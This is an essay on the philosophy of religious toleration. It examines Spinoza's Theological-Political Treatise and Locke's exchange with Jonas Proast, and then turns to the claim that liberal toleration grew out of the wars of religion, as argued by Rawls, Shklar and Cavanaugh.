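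Amsterdam's Jewish community had expelled Spinoza in 1656 for "abominable heresies", and strict Calvinists had campaigned against the philosophy of Descartes in the Dutch universities. Spinoza wrote the *Theological-Political Treatise* to attack the prejudices of theologians, to answer the charge that he was an atheist, and to defend what he called the freedom to philosophize. Scholars generally suppose that Koerbagh's death prompted him to publish it. It appeared anonymously in Latin in 1670. The title page names a Hamburg publisher, but Jan Rieuwertsz had secretly published it in Amsterdam.

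### Prophets and their imaginations

In the first chapter of the *Treatise on Theology and Politics* (Jonathan Bennett's modernised version, 2017), Spinoza defines a prophet as someone who interprets God's revelations to people who can only take them on faith. He thought that ordinary reasoning also comes from God, but a geometry teacher is not a prophet, because her pupils can come to see that a theorem is true as clearly as she does.

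Spinoza then asks how God's messages reached the prophets, taking his evidence from the Bible alone. He concludes that Moses heard a real voice and that Christ communicated with God mind to mind, while the other prophets saw and heard things with the help of their imaginations. When God called the boy Samuel, for example, Samuel three times mistook the voice for that of the priest Eli, which he heard every day. Prophets therefore needed unusually vivid imaginations but not unusually good minds. Solomon, the wisest of men, was not a great prophet, while the servant Hagar had the gift of prophecy.

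His main evidence is that revelations varied with the people who received them. Elisha was angry with the king and could not foretell anything cheerful until a musician calmed him. Isaiah saw God clothed and on a royal throne, and Ezekiel saw him as a fire. The Magi believed in astrology and learned of Christ's birth from a star. Joshua thought the sun went round the earth, so when the daylight lasted unusually long he believed the sun had stopped. Spinoza suggests that ice in the air might have bent the light.

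Spinoza argues that revelation did not change the prophets' theoretical opinions, and that nobody has to believe them about astronomy or the nature of God. He makes an exception for their moral teaching, although a prophet could have picked up his morals from his neighbours, just as Joshua picked up his astronomy. Spinoza defends this exception by arguing that everything the prophets taught about morals agrees with reason.

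Calvin's case for executing heretics relied on the penalties in the law of Moses. Spinoza answers that these laws were made for the Hebrew state and bound even the Hebrews only while that state lasted. But this answer makes the agreement between scripture and reason less impressive, because whenever reason rejects a command, Spinoza can classify it as an old local law.

### Moral certainty and proof

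A person who follows the proof of a theorem sees that it must be true and needs no further assurance. Spinoza calls this *mathematical certainty*. A vision cannot provide it, because people can vividly imagine things that are false. When God promised Abraham the land, Abraham asked for a sign. Spinoza thinks Abraham trusted God but wanted to know that the promise really came from God.

The prophets' certainty rested on three things:

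1. They imagined what was revealed as vividly as people perceive things when awake.
2. They received a sign.
3. Their hearts were set only on what is right and good, which Spinoza considers the main thing.

Together these gave them *moral certainty*, which is enough assurance to settle a matter for practical purposes but not to rule out error. Spinoza cites Deuteronomy's warning about false prophets whose signs come true. He holds that God never deceives the pious, but adds that nobody can be sure of being God's chosen instrument. Each sign also had to suit the prophet's opinions, so a sign that convinced one prophet might not have convinced another. A proof doesn't depend on its audience in this way. Chillingworth had used the same term for the assurance that good testimony gives, but Spinoza's version depends much more on the speaker's character.

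Later readers are in a weaker position than the prophets, since they have the signs and the teaching but not the visions. In chapter 15 of the *Treatise*, Spinoza admits that reason cannot prove that people can be saved by obedience alone, without understanding God. He thinks it sensible to accept this doctrine anyway, because many prophets attested it, it comforts people who are not good at reasoning, it benefits the state, and believing it does no harm. He adds that most of what people do is uncertain and risky, so it would be foolish to accept only what they can prove.

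That is fair as advice about how to live, but only the first of his four reasons is evidence that the doctrine is true. The other three are that it is comforting, useful and harmless, and a false belief can be all of these. The first reason is also weaker than it looks, because the prophets' authority rests partly on signs and Spinoza denies that miracles are possible. A fulfilled prediction could still serve as a sign, but he does not explain how it would show that God had sent the prophet.

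Calvin had relied on the inner witness of the Holy Spirit. Spinoza replies that the Spirit testifies only to good works, and is just the peace of mind that follows from them. He holds that reason is the only witness on questions of theory, and that anyone who claims another is boasting or trying to avoid admitting that he has lost an argument.

### A creed of seven articles

Spinoza finds one message everywhere in scripture, which is to love God above everything and one's neighbour as oneself. Loving one's neighbour means treating him with justice and charity. Everything else in the Bible serves to make people obey this command. Spinoza points out that God praised the patriarchs' trust although they did not even know his proper name, and that nobody can become knowledgeable by being ordered to. He defines faith as holding those beliefs about God without which obedience would be impossible,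 and lists them in chapter 14:

1. God exists, and is supremely just and merciful.
2. There is only one God.
3. God is present everywhere, or sees everything.
4. God has supreme authority over all things and is under no obligation to anyone.
5. Worship of God consists only in justice and charity.
6. Everyone who obeys God by living in this way is saved, and everyone else is lost.
7. God pardons those who repent.

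Spinoza includes each article because it supports obedience. He includes the third because people who thought God could fail to notice things would doubt the fairness of his justice, and the seventh because everyone sins and would otherwise despair. He leaves open whether God is fire, spirit, light or thought, and whether God acts freely or from necessity, because the answers make no difference to how people treat each other. He holds that each person should interpret the articles in whatever way helps him obey wholeheartedly.

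For Spinoza, a belief is pious or impious depending on how it makes the believer behave, so someone can believe a falsehood piously or a truth impiously. He quotes a Dutch proverb, "no heretic without a text", and does not mind that every sect fits scripture to its own opinions, but he objects when a sect refuses others the same freedom. In his view, those who persecute honest and just people over doctrine are the real Antichrists.

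Castellio had also ranked conduct above doctrine, but Spinoza added a rule for deciding which doctrines matter. Honest people could plainly disagree about his seven doctrines, though he claimed they could not. A Catholic who thought the sacraments essential to worship would deny the fifth, and Luther had taught that people can do nothing towards their own salvation, which is hard to reconcile with the sixth. Most Christians of 1670 would have had to give up part of their own creed to accept Spinoza's.

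The first article causes a different problem, because Spinoza says both that a person who does not believe in God cannot obey him and that anyone whose works are good has faith. A just and charitable atheist is a counterexample to the first claim, unless he believes in God without realizing it.

### The sovereign's control of worship

Readers who expect Spinoza to separate religion from government will find chapter 19 a surprise. He distinguishes inward devotion, which belongs to each individual, from the outward practice of religion, which he places under the sovereign, meaning the person or assembly that holds supreme power. His argument has four steps:

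1. Justice and charity become law only when the sovereign commands them.
2. Nothing good survives if the state collapses, so an act that helps a neighbour but harms the state is impious.
3. Private people can learn what the public good requires only from the sovereign's decrees.
4. The sovereign therefore decides what religious duty requires in practice, and people who want to obey God must obey the sovereign.

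Spinoza gives the sovereign the power to appoint ministers, settle the foundations of the church and its doctrine, and control excommunication. He fears that clergy with these powers would become a second government. His example is the papacy, which he says gradually brought kings under its control. He thinks even the genuine prophets of Israel did more harm than good when they rebuked kings in public. He allows someone with a certain and indubitable revelation to disobey, but like Hobbes he lets the sovereign judge such claims. He argues that Christ's disciples could preach without permission because Christ had given them miraculous powers, and that nobody without such powers may follow their example.

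An obvious objection is that Spinoza takes authority from the clergy only to give it to the state. He considers a version of this when he asks who will defend piety if the rulers are impious, and he replies by asking who will defend it if the clergy are. His reply shows that the clergy are no safer guardians of piety than rulers, but it offers a persecuted congregation no protection from either.

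Spinoza's better reply is that his sovereign rules on what people may do, not on what is true. A magistrate who closes a chapel to keep public order need not claim to understand the Trinity. But the congregation has still lost its chapel, and Spinoza gives it nobody to appeal to. He holds that everything in nature has a right to do whatever it has the power to do. Big fish therefore eat little ones by natural right, and a sovereign loses the right to do something only when he loses the power to do it.

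He expected this to restrain rulers, since they would lose their power if they gave absurd commands. He also thought it almost impossible for most of a large assembly to agree on an absurdity. But a large assembly had already sentenced James Nayler, and Louis XIV would keep his throne after revoking the Edict of Nantes.

### Judgment that nobody can hand over

In the final chapter, Spinoza argues that people who form a state give up the right to act entirely as they see fit, but cannot give up their ability to judge. In the older translation reproduced in the Online Library of Liberty's *Benedict de Spinoza on the natural right every person has to think*, a man cannot abdicate the right to judge "even with his own consent". Because Spinoza equates right with power, a ruler who cannot control people's thoughts has no right over them either.

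Spinoza agrees that speech can be treasonable. A citizen may argue that a law is unreasonable and ask the sovereign to repeal it, provided he obeys it in the meantime and speaks from reason and not from anger, hatred or deceit. If he tries to make people hate the government, he is a rebel. Some opinions are subversive in themselves, such as the view that nobody has to keep promises or that each person should live as he likes, because anyone who accepts them has already withdrawn from the agreement on which the state depends.

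Spinoza overstates how hard it is to control thought. He admits in the same chapter that one person can influence another's judgment in almost incredible ways, and he claims in the preface that Muslims had filled people's heads with so many prejudices that they had no room left for doubt. Augustine needed much less control than this, because he wanted to use fear only to make people listen.

The better arguments in the chapter concern the harm censorship does. If it worked, people would constantly think one thing and say another, and nobody could trust anyone. In practice it fails, because even wise people cannot keep quiet. Greedy people and flatterers comply easily, so the laws mainly catch people too honest to hide their opinions. Executing such a person turns the scaffold into a stage for his courage. Laws about doctrine also make quarrels worse, because each party fights harder when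 it hopes to get the law on its side. Spinoza thought the Dutch had learned this from the struggle between Remonstrants and Counter-Remonstrants. He added that the arts and sciences depend on people whose judgment is free.

Spinoza offers Amsterdam as proof that freedom is safe, since people of every nation and sect lived together there in harmony. He writes that before lending a man money, they asked only whether he was rich or poor and whether he was honest. Spinoza published this within about a year of Koerbagh's death in one of the city's prisons.

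Spinoza's principles might not even have saved Koerbagh. Spinoza defends authors partly by arguing that they write mostly for the learned, as he did in his own Latin book, which he asked the common people not to read. Koerbagh had written for anyone who could read Dutch, and a prosecutor might have said that his ridicule came from contempt rather than reason.

Spinoza gives worshippers less freedom than authors. If the sovereign bans the mass, a Catholic may still believe that God requires it and may publish a calm argument for lifting the ban, but he may not attend. Spinoza considers this a small loss because he holds that worship consists only in justice and charity. The Catholic rejects that doctrine, so he thinks Spinoza has denied him the freedom to perform his religious duty.

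*Freethought and Freedom*, published on a libertarian website, gives a more generous reading, praising Spinoza for admitting no exceptions to religious freedom, even for atheists, Jews or Catholics. This is right about belief. He also approved of Amsterdam's policy of protecting the followers of every sect, however hated, as long as they harmed nobody. But this protection was only a policy, which a sovereign could change if he judged that the public good required it. Locke later denied the magistrate this power over churches.

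### Velthuysen and the question of sincerity

The *Treatise* did not clear Spinoza of the charge of atheism. Lambert van Velthuysen accused him of it in January 1671. Velthuysen was an anticlerical physician in Utrecht who had introduced Hobbes's ideas into Dutch politics, so Spinoza could not dismiss him as an angry preacher. By the end of that year, the Cambridge philosopher Henry More had probably heard that the supposed author was "a Jew first, after a Cartesian, and now an atheist", according to the editors' introduction to More's *Another Letter to V.C.*

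Velthuysen thought the book taught atheism by disguised arguments. If everything happens by necessity, he reasoned, God gives no commands and nobody has reason to expect reward or punishment. He also complained that Spinoza could not show that Muhammad was not a true prophet. Spinoza replied that a man who needs the threat of punishment to behave well does not love virtue. He also thought that Muslims who practised justice and charity were saved, whatever they believed about Muhammad. This view of Muslims follows directly from his seven articles, and it would have confirmed most Christians' suspicions. The two men later became friendlier, according to a note to Spinoza's *Correspondence*. Spinoza urged Velthuysen to write out his objections, saying there was nobody whose arguments he would more willingly consider.

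Modern readers disagree about how sincerely Spinoza respected scripture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza* argues that he valued religion because simple piety offers most people a path to blessedness they would not otherwise find. The Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Spinoza* presents the book as an attack on biblical revelation in the name of philosophy.

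A note to chapter 16 gives good evidence for the second reading. Spinoza says there that reason cannot conceive of God as laying down laws like a prince, yet his creed describes a God whom people obey and who pardons them. He apparently thought parts of the creed false if taken literally. But he hardly hid this, since he says in chapter 14 that articles of faith need to be pious more than true. He may well have disbelieved much of the Bible's theology and still thought that its moral influence was good. A Calvinist who suspected this had reason to distrust his account of faith, but the arguments about hypocrisy and faction in chapter 20 do not depend on that account.

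### A morality open to everyone

Spinoza thus rejects the first premise of the case for compulsion, as far as doctrine is concerned, and the fourth, that force can correct error. His own remarks about influence weaken his answer to the fourth. Unlike Castellio, he does not rely on the obscurity of the disputed questions, and he was confident about many of them.

Spinoza also held that things are good for people to the extent that they increase people's power to live and act, and that anyone who reasons carefully can see that peace and mutual help do this. On this view, moral knowledge requires no privileged access. A resident of Münster in 1534 could work out whether it was right to drive his neighbours out of their homes for refusing baptism without first finding out whether God had spoken to Jan Matthys.

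Spinoza's political theory makes that question harder to ask. He defines justice as giving people what the civil law assigns to them, and says that the supreme power cannot wrong a subject. Once Matthys's followers controlled the city, they made its laws, so in Spinoza's terms the people they expelled could have called the decree foolish and harmful, but not unjust.

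## No judge on earth: Locke's argument and Proast's reply

John Locke argued that no government has authority over religion, so by his principles the people whom Matthys's followers drove out of Münster could have called the decree unjust. As a young Oxford scholar after the civil wars, Locke had defended the magistrate's right to impose uniform worship in two essays of 1660–62, but by 1667 he had changed his mind. Goldie, introducing his edition of *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), thinks the most likely cause was Locke's new association with Lord Ashley, later the leader of the Whig opposition. He also mentions a visit to Cleves in 1666, where Locke was astonished that Lutherans, Calvinists and even Catholics could worship openly and live in peace.

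Locke wrote the *Letter Concerning Toleration* in Latin in 1685, just after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. It came out in Holland in April 1689, and William Popple's English translation followed that autumn. The next spring Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman who resented the new Toleration Act, published a short, very able reply. The dispute went on, with one long gap, until Locke died in 1704, leaving a fourth letter unfinished.

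### Why souls are not the magistrate's business

Locke begins with what government is for. People form a commonwealth, he says, to protect their *civil interests*, by which he means life, liberty, health, freedom from pain, and possessions such as money, land and houses. A church is a voluntary society that people join in order to worship God and save their souls, and the worst it may do to a member is expel him. Locke then gives three considerations to show that the magistrate's power stops at civil interests. The first is about where a ruler's authority comes from:

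1. A ruler has authority over souls only if God gave it to him or the people consented to it.
2. Nothing shows that God ever authorized one person to compel another to his religion.
3. The people cannot have consented, because nobody can believe something on another person's orders, and worship without belief only adds hypocrisy to a person's other sins.
4. So no ruler has this authority.

Calvin would have rejected the second premise by citing the law of Moses. Locke answers, much as Spinoza had, that this law bound only Israel, where God himself was king and idolatry was therefore treason. No Christian state has that constitution. The third premise is harder to attack, because a man can appoint an agent to run his farm and accept the results, but he cannot appoint one to believe for him. He might still consent to something less, such as a law that makes him listen to sermons, and Proast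 would use this objection.

Locke's next argument is about what force can do:

1. Only sincere faith saves.
2. The power that a magistrate has and other people lack is outward force.
3. Force cannot change what a person believes, because only evidence can do that.
4. So the magistrate's power cannot save anyone.

A magistrate may still argue and teach, as any good man may. Locke later says the principal consideration in the whole controversy is that the ruler's religion, even if true, does no good to a subject who disbelieves it, just as a medicine is useless to a patient whose stomach rejects it.

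He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that force could change minds after all:

1. There is only one way to heaven.
2. Princes disagree about religion as much as they do about their worldly interests.
3. If everyone had to follow his prince, one country would be right and the others would be marching to destruction.
4. People would then owe their salvation or damnation to their place of birth, which is absurd and unworthy of God.

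People largely owe their religion to their birthplace. A child born in Constantinople in 1685 would probably live and die a Muslim whether or not the sultan persecuted anyone. So Locke cannot claim that toleration removes the absurdity of salvation depending on birthplace, but he can say that enforcement makes it worse, because it stops people who were born in the wrong place and have begun to doubt from changing their religion. He adds that he would become a merchant if his prince ordered it, since a prince can compensate him for a trading loss but not for the loss of his soul.

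### Two churches in Constantinople

Locke's best-known argument comes later in the *Letter*, in an example. Two churches, one Arminian and one Calvinist, stand in Constantinople under a Muslim ruler. Someone proposes that the orthodox church should have power over the erroneous one. Locke replies that this is "to say just nothing at all", because "every church is orthodox to itself". His reasoning is roughly this:

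1. A right that belongs to the orthodox church is useless as a rule until someone settles which church is orthodox.
2. Each church believes that it is.
3. No judge in Constantinople or anywhere else on earth can settle the matter by his sentence.
4. So neither church can use the rule to justify punishing the other.

The third premise denies that there is a common judge, meaning someone whose ruling would bind both churches. One of the churches may still be right, and its members may have excellent reasons for what they believe. Locke expects God to give the verdict in the end. His remark that the controversy is equal on both sides need not mean that the two have equally good evidence, since two litigants stand equally before a court even when one of them is lying. A few pages later he takes sides himself, calling several religious opinions false and absurd, including the Catholic doctrine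 that the bread of communion becomes Christ's body, while arguing that the law should leave them alone.

Locke's conclusion does not depend on the lack of a judge on earth. Even if it were plain which church was right, he says, that church would have no right to destroy the other, because churches have no jurisdiction over worldly goods. The sultan could not give it that right either, because he has no authority himself to punish Christians for their articles of faith. A Christian king is in the same position.

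In his *Two Treatises of Government*, also published in 1689, Locke held that people set up governments largely to get a common judge for their quarrels. His reason why they could not appoint one for religion too must be the one Chillingworth gave Edward Knott. A court can make the loser obey but not agree, and a ruling on religion would save nobody who obeyed it without believing it.

### Proast's thorns and briars

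In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), Proast concedes that there is one true religion, that nobody can be saved by it without believing it, and that force cannot produce belief. He also condemns burning, maiming and starving people for religion, arguing that such cruelty makes spectators sympathize with the victims and turns them against the religion of those who inflict it.

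Proast denies that force is therefore useless. It may work "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Most people, he says, take their religion from their upbringing, from someone they admire or from worldly advantage, and grow fond of it because it is theirs. If someone challenges it, they read only their own side's books and become more certain than before. Since neither advice nor pleading will move them, he argues, the only human remedy is to lay thorns and briars in their path, so that discomfort makes them stop and ask whether they have taken the wrong road.

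Proast says only that the penalties should be just uncomfortable enough to make people of ordinary good sense weigh the matter. He argues that if such force is useful and necessary, somebody must have the right to use it, because a wise God would not leave mankind without the means of saving souls. He assigns that right chiefly to the magistrate.

This is Augustine's case for fear combined with instruction, and it defeats Locke's argument about belief as Locke had stated it.

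The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron revived the objection in a 1988 essay, *Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*. He took the argument about belief to be the core of the *Letter*. He agreed that people cannot choose their beliefs at will, but argued that they can choose what to read, whom to hear and what to pay attention to, and that a government can control all of these. It might ban heretical books or make everyone study orthodox ones. Locke's argument would then show only that one way of persecuting is irrational. Waldron also complained that the argument addresses whether persecution works for the persecutor and barely addresses the wrong done to the victim.

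Susan Mendus replied in *Toleration and the Limits of Liberalism* (1989) that a belief must come about in the right way to be genuine, and that beliefs induced by manipulation do not. This argument counts against brainwashing, and it may count against a censor who hides half the evidence. It has less force against Proast, because in his ideal case the fine only prompts the convert to hear both sides and judge for himself.

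### Whom the penalties fall on

Locke answered within weeks, under the name Philanthropus, in *A Second Letter concerning Toleration* (1690), and then at great length in *A Third Letter for Toleration* (1692). In some of his best replies, he asks whether any actual law does what Proast wanted.

If penalties are meant to cure thoughtlessness, they should fall on the thoughtless. But English law punished people who stayed away from the national church, including those who had thought hard about it, and left careless conformists alone. Locke says he asked people of all ranks whether they had ever supposed that the laws on church attendance were meant to make them study religion, and he estimates that not one in twenty had. In the excerpts that Goldie prints, Locke suggests sarcastically that conformists must shed all their ignorance and lust in the church porch. The magistrate is the one person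 nobody ever troubles about his religion, so by Proast's reasoning he is the most likely to be in error.

Locke also asked what happens to a dissenter who considers the matter and still dissents. If the law lets him go, anyone can escape punishment by saying he has considered. If it goes on punishing him, the penalty is for his religion. Proast chose the second course, because he thought nobody could innocently reject the true religion once offered it with sufficient evidence. This is the old charge of obstinacy, and it again assumes the point in dispute.

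The penalties would not stay moderate either. Proast had praised religions established by moderate penal laws, and Locke responded by describing England's. Under Elizabeth I, missing church cost a shilling a Sunday. When that failed, Parliament raised the fine to twenty pounds a month, then allowed the Crown to take two-thirds of an offender's land, and finally added banishment, with death for those who refused to go or came back. Proast had admitted that all coercive power "resolves at last into the Sword", since someone who ignores a small penalty must eventually face a larger one.

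These replies seriously weaken Proast's programme. They are less effective against Waldron's argument, because a government that quietly controls the printing presses does not need to fine anybody. To answer both men, Locke needed a reason why rulers should not have the power at all.

### Knowledge or persuasion

Proast had an apparently simple answer to the example of Constantinople. He was not proposing that every ruler should enforce his own religion, only that rulers should promote the true one. Locke attacks this distinction at the start of the *Third Letter*:

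1. A duty must be something that the person who has it can carry out.
2. To promote the true religion, a magistrate must be guided either by knowledge that it is true or by his belief that it is.
3. Nobody can have knowledge, in the strict sense, of the truths of revealed religion.
4. So the magistrate can only follow his belief.
5. Every magistrate who believes his own religion true is then under the same duty to enforce it.

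Locke uses *knowledge* to mean seeing that something is true, either at once or by a demonstration. Christianity rests on the claim that Jesus rose from the dead in Jerusalem, and nobody can demonstrate a remote historical event. Christians can still believe without hesitation, in his view, since a man can give no greater proof of full persuasion than to venture his soul on it, as every sincere believer does. But he says that "faith it is still, and not knowledge", and that God asks for nothing more.

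If Proast wants magistrates to wait for knowledge before they use force, Locke accepts this, because they will wait forever and no other toleration will be needed. If belief is enough, then "king Louis of good right comes in with his dragoons", the soldiers whom Louis XIV lodged in Huguenot homes to force conversions. Locke says Louis believed in his priests as firmly as Charles II or James II believed in the English clergy, though James is an awkward example because he was a Catholic. Locke claims only that Louis has the same right to judge as a Protestant king, not that he judges as correctly.

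This argument gets its force from its reciprocity, because a Protestant king can claim no right that Louis could not claim too. But the step from belief to misuse needs more support than Locke gives it here. By his strict definition, a jury does not know that a prisoner committed murder either, and Proast could reply, as Beza had replied to Castellio, that nobody abolishes courts because some judges are bad. A rule against murder authorizes the punishment of murderers only, even though juries must apply it using their own judgment.

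But magistrates who judge religions lack the recognized method that courts have for reaching verdicts. Locke thought that few of the world's magistrates followed the true religion, so a general power to enforce the truth would mostly be used to enforce falsehood. He had already used this premise in the argument about birthplace. The political theorist Alex Tuckness, in *Locke and the Legislative Point of View* (2002), defends Locke along these lines, arguing that anyone who lays down a principle for all rulers has to consider what fallible rulers will do with it. "Promote the true religion" may be harmless advice to a ruler who never errs, but Proast derived the duty from the law of nature, which applies to every ruler.

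This also answers Waldron, at least in part. Censorship may well change beliefs, but if most rulers are wrong, more effective censorship will lead more people astray.

### How much of this is scepticism?

Proast accused the *Letters* of promoting scepticism in religion. Locke replied that Proast himself was promoting it, because by claiming that people could know the true religion, he had invited every sceptic to demand a demonstration of Christianity, which nobody could supply.

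Scholars still disagree about which argument is most important to Locke's theory. Waldron thought it was the argument about belief. Goldie thinks it is the separation of church and state, and finds only a limited role for scepticism. He points out that Locke wanted to persuade devout persecutors, who would have stopped reading if he had told them to doubt their creed. Goldie does see some scepticism in Locke's discussion of "things indifferent", which were matters Locke thought God had left open, such as whether to kneel or what a minister should wear.

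Separation is certainly the conclusion Locke most wanted, but it is weaker as a premise. Proast objected that states exist to provide every benefit that government can yield, so if force can help to save souls, saving souls is part of the state's business. Locke replied that by this reasoning an army ought to teach languages and a family ought to administer the sacraments. This reply shows that Proast's principle is too broad, but not that Locke drew the boundary in exactly the right place. Governments have since taken on schools and public health, which many people think reasonable.

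The best reason for not extending the state's authority to religion is that rulers as a class cannot be trusted to find the true religion, even if a particular ruler has found it. A Christian can have this doubt about kings without doubting Christ. In his chapter on enthusiasm, Locke asks whether a person's own conviction is well founded, which is a more searching question than the argument of the *Letter* requires.

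This version is vulnerable because it rests on a claim about how rulers actually behave. If rulers became reliable judges of religion and their subjects could confirm it, most of the argument would fail. Locke would still have the point that a person cannot be saved by a religion he disbelieves, but Proast had already found a way round that.

### Atheists and Catholics

Near the end of the *Letter*, Locke lists people whom the magistrate should not tolerate. They include any church whose members put themselves in the service of a foreign prince, and anyone who teaches that people need not keep promises to heretics or that an excommunicated king loses his crown. His example of divided loyalty is a Muslim who lives under a Christian ruler but owes blind obedience to the mufti of Constantinople, though English readers would have thought of the pope.

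This exclusion follows Locke's principle, because its grounds are civil. Goldie notes that a Catholic who gave up the offending political doctrines could qualify for toleration, and that eighteenth-century Catholics tried to show that their Church did not require those doctrines. But the principle is hard to apply. An English Catholic might swear that he would never help to depose a Protestant king, and a suspicious magistrate could answer that the man's Church permitted him to lie. The magistrate would then be deciding what another man's religion really taught and punishing him for it.

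J. C. Walmsley and Felix Waldmann have published two manuscripts that show Locke working on these limits. The earlier one, from 1667–8, consists of two lists of arguments, one for tolerating Catholics and one against. It had been in the archives of St John's College in Annapolis, according to *Reasons for tolerateing Papists*, a notice from IASH, the Edinburgh institute where Waldmann had been a fellow. Locke drew all twenty-four arguments from a book by Sir Charles Wolseley, according to Law & Liberty's *Divided Loyalty*. One of them is that if a prince should employ all his subjects equally, "the Papist[s] have an equall title".

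Liberal History News (2020) quotes Walmsley as calling the manuscript an origin of liberal ideas that "did include Catholics". But *Locke, Toleration and Political Participation*, a later article by Walmsley and Waldmann, describes it as evidence that Locke's earliest thinking on toleration excluded them. The manuscript lists another man's arguments on both sides, which is weak support for either description. It does show that Locke had considered the case for including Catholics before he rejected it.

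The other, more revealing manuscript, which they published in 2021, contains about 3,000 words of notes on a 1669 book by the clergyman Samuel Parker. Parker wanted the magistrate to control outward worship but leave people free to believe what they liked. He argued that government would collapse without religion. Locke copied this out and asked whether it proved the need for anything more than belief in God in general. If it did not, the state had no reason to impose a particular form of worship.

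The same step excluded atheists from toleration. Locke's answer to Parker reduced the religion that a state needs to one article, but still required people to accept it. If society depends on fear of divine punishment, people who do not believe in God have no reason to keep their promises. Within months Locke had added a passage to his unpublished *Essay concerning Toleration* that classed the atheist among "the most dangerous sorts of wild beasts". So the exclusion was part of his reasoning for toleration as early as 1669.

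In the *Letter* Locke adds that atheists cannot claim toleration on religious grounds because they have no religion. But he had also argued that the law should ignore *speculative* opinions, those that concern only what people believe and injure nobody's civil rights. Atheism is an exception only because he predicts that atheists will break their contracts. Spinoza had allowed no such exception to freedom of belief. A magistrate could test the prediction by checking whether atheists broke their contracts more often than their neighbours, but Locke proposes no such test. A pagan prince who believed that only fear of his own gods kept people honest could use the same reasoning against Christians.

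Locke claimed in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* to demonstrate that God exists, but the demonstration would not help him defend the asymmetry. Although a magistrate who followed it would have knowledge on this point and not just persuasion, Locke had already said that even manifest truth gives no right to punish error.

### Morality and the magistrate

Locke did not extend toleration to morals. He wrote that moral actions fall under the authority of both the magistrate and the conscience, and he thought persecutors hypocritical for burning dissenters while leaving adultery and fraud unpunished. In the *Letter* he limited the magistrate to punishing sins that injure other people or disturb the peace, which excludes greed, idleness and most lying. In the *Third Letter* he went further and asked magistrates to punish drunkenness and "all sorts of Debauchery".

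Proast objected that if Locke could decline to call false worship a vice, other people might decline to call polygamy or concubinage one. Locke replied that they could call murder a virtue if they liked, but that this would not make it an article of faith or a way of worship, and he wanted the law to leave only those alone. This is a fair answer about the scope of his proposal. But an Ottoman sultan and an English king disagreed about polygamy as well as about Christ, and Locke's reply does not explain why rulers who cannot agree about baptism should be trusted to decide which pleasures are vicious.

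Locke treated the two differently because he believed that morality, unlike revelation, could be demonstrated. His example in the *Essay* is that where there is no property there is no injustice. Property is a right to something and injustice is the violation of such a right, so he thought the statement as certain as anything in Euclid. In the *Third Letter* he adds that all nations had learned from reason that a good life was the best worship, but had always appealed to revelation for their ceremonies.

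If Locke was right, the dilemma of knowledge and persuasion does not arise in morals, because a magistrate could know what was wrong and prove it to anyone willing to follow the steps. But his example about property is true only by definition and cannot settle who owns what. His friend William Molyneux urged him to write out the whole demonstration, but he never did. In *The Reasonableness of Christianity* (1695), Locke admitted that unaided reason had never worked out the complete law of nature from clear principles. Until someone does, magistrates must rely on persuasion rather than knowledge in much of morality too, and each prince will consider his own views on matters such as marriage and drink correct.

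The constitution of Carolina, which Locke helped to draft in 1669, shows how badly mistaken people's convictions could be. It let enslaved people join any church they chose but gave their masters absolute power over them, without recognising that their labour, like their worship, was their own affair.

Locke's argument can therefore justify more protection for moral opinions, and for ways of living that affect nobody else, than he allowed. It does not extend directly to disputes about injury, because he thought the purpose of government was to protect people from injury. For those disputes he provides a common judge, whose ruling settles what people must do even if they still disagree about what is right.

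Locke tells the two kinds of case apart by the rule that whatever is lawful at home is lawful in church. A congregation may not sacrifice infants, because killing an infant is a crime anywhere. It may sacrifice a calf, because the owner could have killed the calf in his own yard, and "no injury is thereby done to any one". The magistrate may forbid the sacrifice only if he forbids all slaughter, for instance to rebuild the herds after a cattle plague. The rule works well when everyone agrees about who can suffer an injury. Someone who thought a calf could be wronged would say that Locke had settled the moral question before applying the rule.

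## The wars of religion as an explanation of liberal toleration

According to one explanation of liberal toleration, Europeans learned from decades of killing to leave each other's beliefs alone, and philosophers put the lesson into words. John Rawls and Judith Shklar, two influential American political theorists of the late twentieth century, both used a version of this story to explain where liberalism came from. The dates seem to fit. Castellio wrote his *Advice to a Desolate France* as the French civil wars began, and Locke and Bayle wrote while Louis XIV was undoing the settlement that had ended them.

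Rawls traced liberal toleration to the wars of religion in the introduction to *Political Liberalism* (1993). Medieval Christianity, as he describes it, claimed authority over everyone, made salvation depend on believing a creed, and set out to convert the world. Luther and Calvin rejected the pope but kept these ambitions. Beiner, in *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism*, calls Reformation religion a "replicant twin" of medieval Christianity. Two such religions could not compromise, since the followers of each believed that eternal life was at stake. Rawls thought Europeans resolved the conflict only when they separated the question of how to share a state justly from the question of the highest good. He offered this account as a conjecture. Until people had seen a society with several religions hold together, he thought, rulers could reasonably assume that none would.

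Shklar drew a different lesson from the wars. *Judith Shklar's Subversive Genealogies* (Gambino 2018) quotes her claim in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) that liberalism "was born out of the cruelties of the religious civil wars". Her hero was Montaigne, who ranked cruelty as the worst vice, ahead of any offence against God. On her account, what Christians did to each other in Europe and to the peoples of the Americas exposed a cruelty beneath Christian morality. She thought liberalism began as an attempt to stop officials from being cruel, which believers could support without doubting their creed.

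The version that most people know combines four claims:

- the wars were about religion;
- toleration followed from them;
- philosophers' arguments helped to bring it about;
- liberal states made the peace.

Each can be true or false without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Were they wars of religion?

The theologian William Cavanaugh makes the best-known attack on the first claim in *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009). He calls the story a creation myth for the modern state, in which the state makes peace and saves Europe from religion. He collects more than forty cases in which the two sides did not divide by confession. Cardinal Richelieu, for example, took Catholic France into the Thirty Years' War on the side of Lutheran Sweden, and the second half of that war was largely a contest between two Catholic dynasties, the Habsburgs and the Bourbons.

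Alliances had also crossed religious lines in Germany a century earlier. In 1546 the Catholic emperor Charles V attacked the Schmalkaldic League, an alliance of Lutheran princes, and World History Encyclopedia lists his skilful handling of a Protestant prince, Maurice of Saxony, among the reasons he won. According to a Macmillan history textbook, Catholic France then joined the Protestant side because the French feared that Charles's success would make him too powerful.

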